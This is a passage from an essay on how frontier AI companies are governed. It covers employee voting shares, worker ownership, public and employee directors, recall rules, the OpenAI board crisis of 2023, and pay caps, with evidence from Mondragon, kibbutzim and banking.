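| Staff with no pledge | 3,000 | 57% | None or very few | About 0% |

If the trust and the company then disagree about the fourth director and a simple majority decides, 171 early employees can settle the matter even if everyone else objects. Overruling the trust would also require the founders' share, which any four of the seven founders can direct, so on these figures 175 people could do it.

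A reasonable argument for counting votes this way is that people who have promised shares to charity gain less for themselves when the price rises, so they may judge a dispute about safety more impartially. The rule also favours people who gave up money for a cause over those who joined for the pay. But it gives the most weight to early employees, who received the most stock when it was cheap. Anthropic at first matched their pledges three to one and later made the offer less generous, which gave early staff another reason to pledge. Many of them have worked closely with the founders for years. When the founders and the trust disagree, the employees with the most votes may therefore find it hardest to oppose the founders.

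Class E also expires when the founders' share does. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the founders' share starts to lapse once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, and the company retires it 450 days later. Employees would then lose their votes too, about a year and a half after the number of eligible founders fell below three, while the trust would keep its seats.

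None of this would give the nine testers a vote on the Monday release. At most, they could hope that Class E had once helped choose a director who was willing to ask about it.

### Worker ownership and the cost of computing

Employees could choose every director if they owned the company. The law professor Henry Hansmann studied why employee ownership is common in some industries and rare in others in *When Does Worker Ownership Work?* (1990) and *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996). Lawyers, accountants and taxi drivers have often owned their firms, but workers in large manufacturing companies seldom have.

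Hansmann thought worker-owned firms are rare mainly because workers with different interests find it hard to make decisions together. He gave less weight to the usual explanations, that workers cannot raise enough capital or that they would be unwise to keep their savings and their jobs in the same place. Partners in a law firm do similar work and want similar things, so they can agree on how to share profits and which clients to take. If the owners include engineers, salespeople and cleaners, almost every decision about pay or investment favours one group over another. The owners may spend a lot of time arguing, or a majority may exploit the rest. Outside investors disagree less because nearly all of them want the shares to rise in value.

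United Airlines tested this argument. In 1994 its pilots, machinists and salaried staff accepted pay cuts in return for 55 percent of the shares and three of the twelve board seats. The flight attendants refused to take part. In 2000 the pilots declined overtime during a dispute over their next contract, and the airline had to cancel thousands of flights. It filed for bankruptcy in 2002, after the attacks of September 2001 had devastated the whole industry, so employee ownership was hardly the only cause. But owning the airline had not given its pilots and machinists a common interest.

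A frontier developer would have similar trouble. A small group of researchers might run a laboratory much as partners run a law firm, but the company also employs salespeople whose commissions depend on new models and security staff who would rather delay their release. If the contractors who rate answers became owners too, the differences in pay among owners would be very large.

Raising capital is a much bigger obstacle for AI developers than for the businesses Hansmann studied. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026, or nearly $27 million for each of its 5,300 employees. Thezvi puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about $150 million per employee. Even the Mondragon cooperatives, Spain's large worker-owned group, never had to raise sums like these.

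Hansmann would reply that worker-owned firms can rent what they cannot buy, and Anthropic already rents much of its computing. But it has promised to pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion for cloud services whether or not it uses them. A supplier will accept a promise of that size only from a company whose investors can absorb heavy losses. The Legal 500 records that Google and the chip designer Broadcom together agreed to buy $72 billion of Anthropic's notes. Employee owners would have to take the place of such investors, and they could lose their savings and their jobs at the same time if demand for AI fell.

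A company can raise outside money without giving outsiders voting control. Anthropic's founders have 50.1 percent of the general vote with about a tenth of the shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that holders of Class A, the shares sold to the public, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Investors bought the shares anyway. They might have demanded a lower price if employees had held the founders' votes, since they trust the founders to make the company valuable and might doubt that 5,300 people could agree. This is Hansmann's objection again, but now it concerns the difficulty of reaching agreement rather than the amount of capital.

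### Whether employees would represent the public

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, suggests that staff at AI developers press their leaders to let them elect a representative to the board. The essay gives the idea one sentence and doesn't say who would vote, how long the director would serve or how many seats staff should have. It also suggests works councils to advise executives. Most of the essay explains why staff might do well in these roles. It says researchers hear more criticism than executives do, have less pride at stake in changing their minds and have less reason to maximise the share price. It adds that they come from more varied backgrounds and may spot dangers sooner.

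All of this may be true of the testers, but 14 people cannot elect a director on their own at a company of 5,300. A candidate would also have to appeal to engineers who want their work released and to staff whose jobs depend on sales. A company could reserve a seat for safety researchers, much as German law reserves some seats for union nominees, but other employees might then feel that the director did not represent them.

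Brookings invites readers to imagine how a staff-elected director might have changed a board's discussion about firing a chief executive. At OpenAI, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter in November 2023 threatening to leave unless Altman returned. A director they had elected would probably have voted to keep him, and could at least have warned the rest of the board how staff would react. TIME notes that the employees who joined the campaign held valuable equity. But it is hard to say that they acted against the public, because an independent review later found that the board had dismissed Altman over a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety.

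The interests of staff and the public differ more clearly when a product makes money for the company but puts other people at risk. Volkswagen's workers had good reason to want to sell diesel cars, but the people who breathed the exhaust had no vote at the company. People who lose their jobs to a new model, or whose hospital suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack, have no vote at an AI developer either. An employee director could tell the board what staff know about those risks, but has no authority to accept them on other people's behalf.

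The essay also tries to reassure companies that sharing power with staff can make them faster, and the Finnish results give this some support. But for someone worried about the pace of AI development, this possible speedup is a reason to doubt that employee directors are enough.

### Public directors and public deliberation

In *Where the Law Ends* (1975), the law professor Christopher Stone proposed putting public directors on the boards of the largest companies, and specialist public directors on the boards of companies that kept breaking the law or dealt in unusual hazards. They would check that bad news reached the board, which it failed to do at Volkswagen. Unlike employee directors, they would not depend on the company for their careers.

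The United States has put government directors on the boards of private companies before. Congress added them to the board of the Union Pacific Railroad in the 1860s. At the time, the railroad's insiders were paying inflated prices to Crédit Mobilier, a construction company they controlled. One of the government directors, the congressman James Brooks, obtained Crédit Mobilier shares, and the House censured him in 1873. In 1962 Congress let the president appoint only three of the fifteen directors of Comsat, a private company that ran communications satellites. The law did not make clear how their duties differed from the other directors' duties.

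Who appoints a public director matters even more at an AI developer. If the US president had chosen some of Anthropic's directors in early 2026, those directors might well have pressed the company to accept the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons. An elected government has a better claim to speak for the public than a company's staff, but it is also a customer with its own interests. Letting the public elect these directors, or choosing them by lot, would avoid this problem, but an ordinary citizen would need months of help to follow a frontier developer's board papers.

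Public deliberation requires less of each person. Organisers select a group that resembles the population, give it evidence and expert advice, and ask it for a recommendation. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran a simpler exercise online. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules, which overlapped by about half with its own. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models. The participants could not make Anthropic adopt any of the others, so in Bovens's terms they were consulted, but Anthropic did not have to answer to them.

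From 2009, Facebook treated a user vote on changes to its policies as binding if at least 30 percent of active users took part. In December 2012, about 669,000 people voted, and 88 percent opposed a plan that included abolishing such votes. Facebook had around a billion users, so turnout was less than a tenth of one percent, and the company went ahead with the plan. A small panel selected by lot avoids this problem because its authority depends on resembling the public, not on turnout.

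A citizens' panel could decide months in advance how much help with hacking computer networks is too much for any public model to give. The panel could never meet in time to judge a release planned for Monday, but an employee director who had read the test records could tell the board whether that model exceeded the limit. The board would still need a duty to act on the answer, which neither the panel nor one director could impose.

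## Representatives who can be recalled

An employee director or works council member who stops listening to colleagues normally keeps the seat until the next election. German works council members serve four-year terms, which is longer than Mistral or DeepSeek had existed by late 2026. Recall lets voters remove a representative sooner. Supporters of the Paris Commune treated recall as a principle, but its effects depend on details the Commune never had time to work out.

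### The parts of a recall rule

A recall rule has to specify who can start the process. In France, only the union that nominated a member of a company's social and economic committee can propose removing that member, so a dissatisfied colleague has to persuade the union first. In Germany, a quarter of the workforce can ask the labour court to remove a works council member, but so can the employer, who can use that power to threaten a troublesome delegate. When workers want to remove a whole union, US law avoids this danger by requiring at least 30 percent of the bargaining unit to sign a petition and barring managers from organising it.

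Some rules also require particular grounds. British voters can recall a member of parliament only after a prison sentence, a conviction for false expenses or a suspension of at least ten sitting days. A German labour court will remove a works council member only for a gross breach of legal duties, which does not include agreeing to an unpopular compromise. Californians can recall their governor for any reason.

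A recall procedure also has to provide a successor. In a German works council, a substitute from the last election takes the seat. Californians vote on the recall and the successor on the same ballot. The German parliament can dismiss the chancellor only by electing a replacement, which prevents a majority that agrees only on the dismissal from leaving the country without a government. If a staff delegate's seat stayed empty after a recall, managers would benefit.

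The most important parts of a recall rule are the thresholds for calling a vote and for removing the delegate. In a unit of 1,200 staff, roughly the size of the group that British unions want to represent at DeepMind, a loose rule could let 10 percent of the unit call a vote and a simple majority of the votes cast remove the delegate. A stricter rule could borrow the thresholds that German law sets for employee directors at companies with between 500 and 2,000 staff, where a fifth of the workforce or a works council can call the vote and removal takes three-quarters of the votes cast.

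| | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures to call a vote | 120 | 240 |
| Votes to remove if 300 people vote | 151 | 225 |
| Votes to remove if 900 people vote | 451 | 675 |
| Votes to remove if all 1,200 vote | 601 | 900 |

One large team could use the loose rule to remove a delegate whom most of the office had never thought about. The strict rule would let 301 loyal colleagues keep a delegate whom the other 899 wanted to remove.

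A minimum turnout, meant to stop small groups from deciding a recall, can let the delegate's supporters block it by not voting. Suppose the loose rule also required half the unit, or 600 people, to vote. If 450 people want the delegate out and 200 do not, the delegate loses if all 650 vote. If the 200 supporters stay at home, turnout falls to 450 and the recall fails. Requiring at least 400 votes for removal instead would still protect against small groups, and the 450 would win whether or not the 200 voted.

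### Instructions or judgement

Voters can also control a delegate by issuing binding instructions, as Marx wanted for the Commune's national assembly. Edmund Burke made the best-known argument against this in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owed them his judgement and betrayed them if he gave it up to follow their opinion. He withdrew from the next election there, in 1780, because he expected to lose.

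Suppose staff elect a colleague to a committee that will vote on a model release planned for Monday. On Thursday a staff meeting instructs her to support it. On Saturday testers find that the model can break into a kind of network they had thought was safe. If the instructions bind her, she must vote for the release or call another meeting, and security rules may forbid her from telling that meeting what the testers found. If she is free to use her judgement, she can vote for a delay and afterwards explain as much as she is allowed to.

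But if the meeting had told the delegate to oppose the release, managers could not have persuaded her in private to support it. Instructions therefore protect a delegate from pressure but make it hard for her to respond to news. Recall without instructions is a compromise, since she can vote as she thinks best but may have to defend the vote soon afterwards.

Company law also favours the compromise. Directors owe their duties to the company, so they cannot promise to follow staff instructions, but recall is easier to arrange. In Delaware, a class of shareholders that elects a director can generally also remove that director, so a developer could create a class of shares that gives its staff both powers.

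### Mondragon

For decades, worker-members of the Mondragon co-operatives in Spain's Basque Country have been able to elect and remove their representatives. Each worker-member has one vote in the co-operative's general assembly, whatever their job. The assembly elects a governing council, usually for four years, and can dismiss council members before their terms end. The council appoints the chief executive, so worker-members who lose confidence in the chief executive must persuade the council to act or replace the council.

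*Corporate bodies in the co-operative* (Nagore Aparicio, 2024) lists three further bodies that a co-operative may have: an oversight commission, a social council and an appeals committee. In Mondragon, the social council represents members as workers and advises on matters such as pay and conditions. Members can take complaints there without trying to unseat anyone.

Mondragon does not appear to publish figures on how often assemblies remove council members. In its best-known internal conflict, workers at Ulgor, its original appliance maker, went on strike in 1974 over a new system for grading jobs. The elected governing council expelled 17 of the strike's leaders. The general assembly could have overruled the council but upheld the expulsions, and members voted to readmit the leaders a few years later.

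Members do turn out for large decisions. In March 2023 almost 90 percent of the worker-members of Fagor Ederlan Tafalla, a car-parts maker, attended an assembly on making it a full workers' co-operative, and more than 70 percent of the votes were in favour. The change ended the parent company's right to seats on the governing council. But Mondragon's larger co-operatives also own conventional subsidiaries, most of whose employees have no vote, much like the contractors an AI developer relies on.

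Data on recall in unions and works councils are just as scarce. US law requires unions to have an adequate way of removing officers guilty of serious misconduct, but there is no national count of removals. The best long-run data come from politics. Californians have tried to recall state officials nearly 180 times since 1913. Eleven of those attempts reached the ballot, and six succeeded. The removal rate could understate the effect of recall, since officials may change their behaviour to avoid a vote.

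### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI had no recall rule in 2023, but its staff helped remove most of its board within five days. The nonprofit board had six members: Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who ran the company together; the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The independent directors held no equity, as OpenAI (2023) pointed out when it announced Altman's dismissal.

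Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. In sworn testimony, published as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had waited until most directors were not "obviously friendly with Sam", which happened when three other directors left during 2023. He then sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it in a disappearing email, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

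Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her account with the other people it named. The memo accused Altman of lying about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever testified that he did not know whether the review had taken place. He still believed what Murati had told him, though he said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

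The directors had other reasons too. McCauley listed Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies and the complaints of senior managers, and said the board doubted it "could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, Newsday reported. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

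Staff heard almost none of this at the time. On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave no example. It made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed.

The dismissal also threatened a sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The Information reported that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the deal to collapse or the price to fall. By that night the sale looked safe again, as staff worked to bring Altman and Brockman back.

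The same day, executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but the talks were very brief. On Sunday the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, promised jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to join them.

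On Monday, staff published a letter telling the board that it "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" (Neowin, *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*). The signatories threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. They also suggested new directors, including Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive. The letter had nearly 500 signatures at an early count. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

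Murati and Sutskever both signed; staff had pressured Sutskever all weekend. Investors were considering legal action against the board. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to Altman's return as chief executive. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined. The share sale went ahead. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. A $1 billion sale would average about $1.3 million for each of the 770 employees, although former staff and other investors could sell too.

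### A recall without rules

In an ordinary recall, voters remove a representative they elected. OpenAI's employees had elected neither the board nor Altman. They removed most of the board, which in Bovens's terms was the forum, and restored Altman, the actor.

They also did it without any of the safeguards in a recall rule. Colleagues could see who had signed, and the directors did not present their evidence. Staff had little control over who joined the new board. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some candidates and approved others (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Altman took part too. GeekWire described a text exchange with him and Nadella in which Microsoft's chief technology officer answered one name with a "strong, strong no". Taylor testified that the outgoing board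 had technically made the appointments.

There is a good case that the staff judged correctly. They worked with Altman every day, while the independent directors saw the company mostly through board meetings. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. The directors wanted hundreds of people to accept an abrupt change of leadership but would not explain it. If the staff were right that the company was about to collapse, reinstating Altman may have been the best remaining way to pursue its mission. Sutskever, who had started the process, voted for Altman's return and said he had not wanted OpenAI destroyed.

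But staff also had money at stake, and the letter put pressure on anyone who hesitated. McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Microsoft's promise meant employees had much less to lose by leaving, particularly once the company said it would match their pay. Toner testified that the promise "significantly increased the credibility" of their threat to leave. Nadella said he made the offer because employees were already planning to leave. He also denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026).

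Loyalty, money and concern for the company were all reasons to sign, so the letter cannot show which of them motivated people. It is also weak evidence that 97 percent of staff trusted Altman. By Monday the choice was between his return and a company with almost no staff, and someone who thought him dishonest could reasonably prefer his return. Murati signed even though she had supplied much of the evidence against him.

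The staff were entitled to an explanation, and the board was wrong to withhold it. But they removed the directors before seeing the evidence, so they could not have judged whether Altman's dismissal was justified. Later inquiries did not settle the matter. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that a law firm's review had found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", but it published only a summary. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit over the company's mission because he had filed it too late, so the jury did not need to decide who had been right in 2023.

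The new board also knew less about safety. Nadella had proposed mostly business leaders because, he testified, "I didn't think the challenge was safety." Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI on preparing for advanced AI, told the same court that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. During 2024 the company disbanded her team and another that worked on keeping highly capable AI under human control. The change of directors may not have caused this, but the staff's revolt had helped to install the board that allowed it.

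### Capture and timidity

The best reason for recall is that managers have many ways to win over a delegate. They meet her every week, decide what she sees, and can offer her a better job when her term ends. If colleagues can remove her next month, she has to keep showing them what she has achieved. Recall works only if colleagues can tell that something is wrong. Volkswagen's managers secretly paid for the goodwill of employee representatives, so voters with a right of recall would have had no reason to use it until the scandal broke.

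Recall could also make a delegate afraid to support an unpopular safety decision. Suppose she votes to delay the Monday release by thirty days, and 150 people in the product group lose a bonus. Under the loose rule, those people have more than enough signatures to force a vote, and nobody can point to the attack that the delay prevented.

Judges in California have faced similar pressure. In 2016 campaigners began an effort to recall Judge Aaron Persky after he gave a student convicted of sexual assault six months in jail. In *Incentive Effects of Recall Elections* (2022), Sanford Gordon and Sidak Yntiso found that sentences in six counties became markedly harsher when the campaign was announced, although it targeted only Persky and voters did not remove him until 2018. This is evidence that a threat of recall can quickly change the decisions of people whom nobody has tried to recall. Judges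 are not staff delegates, however, and some people will think the harsher sentences were right.

Limiting recall to fixed grounds would protect the delegate who delayed the release. A rule could allow recall for taking undisclosed benefits, missing meetings or misleading colleagues, but not for a vote on safety. However, it would also protect a delegate who attended every meeting and always sided with management. The protection would mean little unless someone independent decided whether the grounds had been met.

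A cooling-off period is less restrictive. Staff might have to wait sixty days after a safety decision before petitioning to recall a delegate, which would give tempers time to cool and the delegate time to publish her reasons. Similarly, under American labour law, workers generally cannot petition to remove a union in the year after it wins an election. However, a delegate whom managers have won over could approve another dangerous release during those sixty days.

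A developer could also have separate delegates for working conditions and for safety. The rules could make it easy for staff to recall the delegates who negotiate over pay and overtime, because employees bear most of the consequences and can usually reverse a mistake. A safety delegate could serve a single fixed term, so that she would not have to worry about re-election, and only an outside panel could remove her, for misconduct. This seems the better arrangement for decisions about releases, where most of the people at risk do not work for the company and could not vote in a recall. She would still need to explain her decisions to someone, because otherwise the protection that keeps her from being timid would also make her unaccountable.

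None of these designs would have saved OpenAI's board, because its employees could threaten to leave without a recall rule. A secret ballot, held after the directors published their reasons, might have shown how many of the 747 who made that threat wanted Altman back and how many only wanted to keep the company together. But the staff could have left for Microsoft before anyone counted the votes.

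## Limits on pay and the influence of equity

Limits on pay are meant to prevent conflicts of interest like the one OpenAI's staff faced in November 2023, when the sale of their shares seemed to depend on Altman's return. Supporters make three arguments for such limits, each of which applies to different people at an AI developer.

One argument for limiting pay is that elected delegates should live like the people they represent. This was part of the appeal of the Paris Commune's pay cap. German law follows the same principle for works council members, who keep their ordinary pay and may not profit from the office. Volkswagen nevertheless paid the head of its works council as much as €750,000 in one year. In January 2023, Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the acquittals of managers charged over such payments.

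Another argument for modest pay is that it deters people who want to be delegates or executives for the money. The evidence from politics is mixed. Italian mayors earn considerably more in towns just above 5,000 inhabitants than in towns just below, and Stefano Gagliarducci and Tommaso Nannicini (2013) found that the higher pay attracted better-educated candidates and that better-paid mayors ran their towns more efficiently. But Raymond Fisman and colleagues (2015) studied the equalisation of salaries in the European Parliament and found that higher pay brought in members from less selective universities and made sitting members keener to stand again.

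The third argument is that people who profit when a model sells should not decide whether it is safe to release. This applies to executives and directors, and to any staff who vote on releases or run the tests. It can conflict with the wish to keep delegates' circumstances close to those of their colleagues. If most staff own shares, a typical delegate will too, but a delegate who votes on releases should own none.

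### Caps on salaries

The simplest limit is a fixed sum, like the Paris Commune's 6,000 francs, but somebody has to revise it as prices rise. A limit set as a ratio rises automatically with wages. If top pay cannot exceed six times the lowest wage, executives at the limit must raise the pay of the lowest-paid staff before they can raise their own. A ratio to the median wage gives them a reason to raise pay in the middle of the company but not at the bottom.

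Mondragon's co-operatives began in the 1950s with top pay at three times the lowest. They later raised the ratio to about six, partly because conventional firms were hiring their managers away. The ratio covers most of what a Mondragon manager can earn from the business, because worker-members have no shares to sell on a stock market. Their part of the profits goes into personal capital accounts in proportion to their pay, and they normally withdraw it when they leave or retire.

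In November 2013, about 65 percent of Swiss voters rejected a nationwide pay limit of 12 to 1, under which nobody could earn more in a month than the lowest-paid person in the same company earned in a year. The youth wing of the Social Democratic Party had proposed the limit, which counted bonuses and benefits as well as salary. Opponents had warned that companies would move abroad or outsource their worst-paid jobs.

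An AI developer could easily avoid the rule by outsourcing its lowest-paid work. A contractor who rates a model's answers full-time for $14 an hour earns about $29,000 a year, so a 12 to 1 limit that counted this pay would hold executives to about $350,000. If the raters work for a supplier and the developer's own lowest salary is $140,000, the limit rises to $1.68 million, even though the raters' pay has not changed.

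### Pay and equity at AI developers

Salaries are the smaller part of pay at the leading developers. OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. Jacobs's *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* puts stock compensation at a projected 46 percent of OpenAI's revenue, compared with 15 percent at Google before it went public.

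The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary show that shares made up most of its spending on staff in 2025. It spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff, or about £2.3 million each, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. Shares accounted for £168 million and salaries for £87 million, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*. BriefTea calculates that the average was 58 times what a typical full-time worker in Britain earns.

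Anthropic's staff have built up far larger holdings over several years. At the flotation price of $83 a share, employees other than the founders held about $232 billion, or $44 million each on average. Individual holdings vary widely because options granted up to the end of 2023 let early staff buy shares for an average of 52 cents. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* cites an estimate by Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million, up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million and 5,100 hold more than $1 million. Sacra estimated that only about 2,800 current and former employees had $1 million or more, but it counted only vested equity, which employees have already earned the right to keep, and valued the company slightly lower.

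### What a release is worth to the people deciding on it

Suppose one of the testers works at Anthropic, earns $300,000 a year and owns 120,000 shares. At $83 each, her shares are worth $9.96 million, which is near the middle for the company's employees if Hill is right. If the Monday release goes ahead and raises the company's value by 10 percent, her shares gain $996,000, more than three years' salary.

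In 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative job at $140,000 to $190,000 a year. If $140,000 were its lowest salary, Mondragon's ratio would cap salaries at $840,000. The tester's salary is well below that, as was Dario Amodei's base salary of $700,000 at the end of 2025. The chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, would lose $10,000 of his $850,000 salary. All of them would still gain the full 10 percent on their shares.

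| | Salary | Holding | Change in salary under a 6 to 1 cap | Gain from a 10 percent rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester (invented) | $300,000 | 120,000 shares | None | $996,000 |
| Krishna Rao | $850,000 | 14 million options, as granted in 2024 | –$10,000 | $116 million |
| Dario Amodei | $700,000 | 245 million shares | None | $2.04 billion |

The holdings of Rao and Amodei come from the prospectus, as Financial Express reports it.

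A cap on total pay would also limit equity grants, but it would not limit most of the gain from them, because companies value shares and options on the day they grant them. In June 2025 Amodei received 992,500 options, which the prospectus valued at $4.03 million. At the flotation price they were worth about $80 million.

These figures overstate the tester's reason to oppose a delay. If the company postpones the release by thirty days, she loses only her share of what the company loses by being late, which may be little unless a rival releases a similar model first. Her shares would also fall if the model caused a scandal, so they give her a reason to prevent accidents that customers or courts would blame on Anthropic, but not harm that victims cannot trace to the company. Someone with $10 million also may not care very much about another million, and can afford to resign.

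### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI once limited gains from the company's growth. When it created its commercial arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that was to go to the nonprofit. Later investors were to have lower caps. The cap also applied to employees' stakes.

Until their returns reached the cap, OpenAI's investors gained from a successful release exactly as ordinary shareholders would, so the cap did little to make anyone hesitate over an ordinary product. It would have encouraged caution only after investors had become enormously rich, when further growth would have been worth nothing to them but a disaster could still have reduced their payout. This suited the cap's original purpose, which was to stop a few investors from collecting most of the wealth that artificial general intelligence might create.

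OpenAI dropped its profit cap when it restructured in October 2025, and investors and staff received ordinary shares. Altman had said in May that the cap made sense when one company looked likely to dominate the field, but not when there were many strong competitors. Investors could put money into those competitors without a cap, so OpenAI found its own cap hard to keep. Similarly, a company that limits its employees' pay on its own risks losing them to competitors that don't.

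### Equal pay and exit in the kibbutz

The best evidence on whether skilled people leave when an organisation limits their pay comes from the kibbutzim, Israeli communities that for decades divided all their income equally. Members owned no private property and lost their share of the common assets if they left. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2007) uses a simple model to explain why equal sharing lasted so long.

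Suppose half the members of a kibbutz could earn θH outside, the other half could earn only θL, and the kibbutz owns assets worth K per member. Equal sharing gives everyone (θH + θL)/2 + K. The more productive members stay if this is at least θH, so K must be at least (θH – θL)/2. For example, if the two groups could earn $100,000 and $60,000 outside, pooling their earnings gives each member $80,000. The common assets must provide at least another $20,000 per member, or the higher earners will do better by leaving.

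Abramitzky used a debt crisis to test the model. In 1985 the Israeli government brought down inflation with a programme that left many kibbutzim with heavy debts. The damage to each kibbutz depended largely on when it had borrowed, and new rules then stopped the kibbutzim from covering one another's losses. Communities with previously similar living standards suddenly differed in wealth for reasons that had little to do with their members.

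Among 184 kibbutzim, the wealthier ones lost fewer members and later stayed closer to equal pay. A one-standard-deviation increase in wealth raised the probability of keeping full equality from 13.6 to 25.8 percent. Kibbutzim with stronger socialist leanings, measured by voting and by membership of the more radical kibbutz movement, also stayed more equal. But wealth alone explained 14 percent of the variation in equality, compared with only 6 percent for ideology alone. Voting for socialist parties did not predict how many members left.

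To find out who left, he followed individuals from the 1983 census to the 1995 census, a period when the kibbutzim still shared equally. Of 1,577 members in the sample, 343 moved out. Members with at least a high-school education were 9.8 percentage points more likely to leave than the rest. A highly skilled job raised the chance of leaving by more than 8 points, and a low-skilled one reduced it by more than 9.

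*The effect of redistribution on migration* (Abramitzky, 2009) found that people who left kibbutzim were more skilled than people who left other rural areas. This suggests that equal pay contributed to these differences, which could otherwise have arisen only because educated people often leave the countryside. People who left kibbutzim also earned more in the city than comparable people who had always lived there.

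### Would AI researchers leave?

AI researchers have much stronger reasons to leave than kibbutz members had. A researcher in San Francisco may be able to change employers without giving up their home and community, as a kibbutz member who left had to do. In 2025 Meta offered some senior researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and hired more than 20 people from OpenAI. According to Jacobs, OpenAI responded with one-off bonuses, some worth millions.

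Unvested shares also discourage employees from leaving, as common property did in the kibbutz, because an employee who resigns loses them. In International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, links Anthropic's very low staff turnover to the money people would give up by leaving. A developer that cut its equity grants would pay its researchers less and remove a reason for them to stay.

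A cap is much milder than equal pay. A limit of $5 million a year on salary and new shares would affect only the best-paid people at most developers, and even under equal pay, nearly four-fifths of the people in the kibbutz sample stayed. Some researchers would accept less money to work somewhere they trusted. The kibbutz results suggest that developers should not rely on this, though they measure the convictions of whole communities, not those of the individuals who left.

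A developer that capped pay on its own would therefore probably lose some of its best researchers, although we cannot predict how many from the kibbutz numbers. If they went to a less careful rival, the cap could make AI more dangerous. A law that applied to every developer would prevent this within one country, but researchers could still move abroad or found companies. Capping only delegates' pay carries little of this risk, because a researcher who dislikes the pay can stay in research.

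### Bonus caps and deferred pay in banking

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments tried to make bankers more cautious by regulating their pay. From 2014 the European Union limited senior bankers' bonuses to the size of their fixed pay, or twice that if shareholders agreed. Stefano Colonnello, Michael Koetter and Konstantin Wagner (2023) found that banks made up for the cap by raising executives' fixed pay. They also found no reduction in risk-taking, though they called this evidence only suggestive. Britain abolished its version of the cap in October 2023.

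In a laboratory experiment for the Bank of England, Qun Harris and colleagues found that participants chose safer projects when the rules capped their bonuses or took back part of them after a loss. The effect largely disappeared when participants had to reach a high target to earn any bonus. Rivalry could similarly weaken the effect of such rules at AI developers, where being second to release a model may be worth much less than being first.

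Regulators also made banks delay part of each bonus so that the banks could cancel it if a loan or trade later went wrong. Anya Kleymenova and İrem Tuna (2021) studied British banks after such rules took effect and found that the banks contributed less to the risk of a wider crisis, but that more of their chief executives chose to leave. Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp (2022) concluded from a theoretical model that very long delays backfire and that moderate ones reliably help only when managers have good alternatives elsewhere, a condition that AI researchers certainly meet.

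AI developers have mostly been moving towards paying employees earlier. OpenAI ended a rule that made new employees wait six months before any of their equity vested. Most of Anthropic's restricted shares vest over four years, but when the company went public it let staff sell 10 percent of their holdings on the first day and another 35 percent after its next results. Companies that go public usually make employees wait three to six months before selling any shares.

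Longer vesting periods would help only if harm from a model lowered the share price before the shares vested. Many bank executives held large amounts of their own banks' stock in 2008. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz (2011) found that these executives lost heavily in the crisis, and that banks whose chief executives had interests closer to shareholders' did no better than others and may have done worse. The executives seem to have thought the risks were worth taking. An AI executive who thinks a model is safe will release it however long the shares take to vest.

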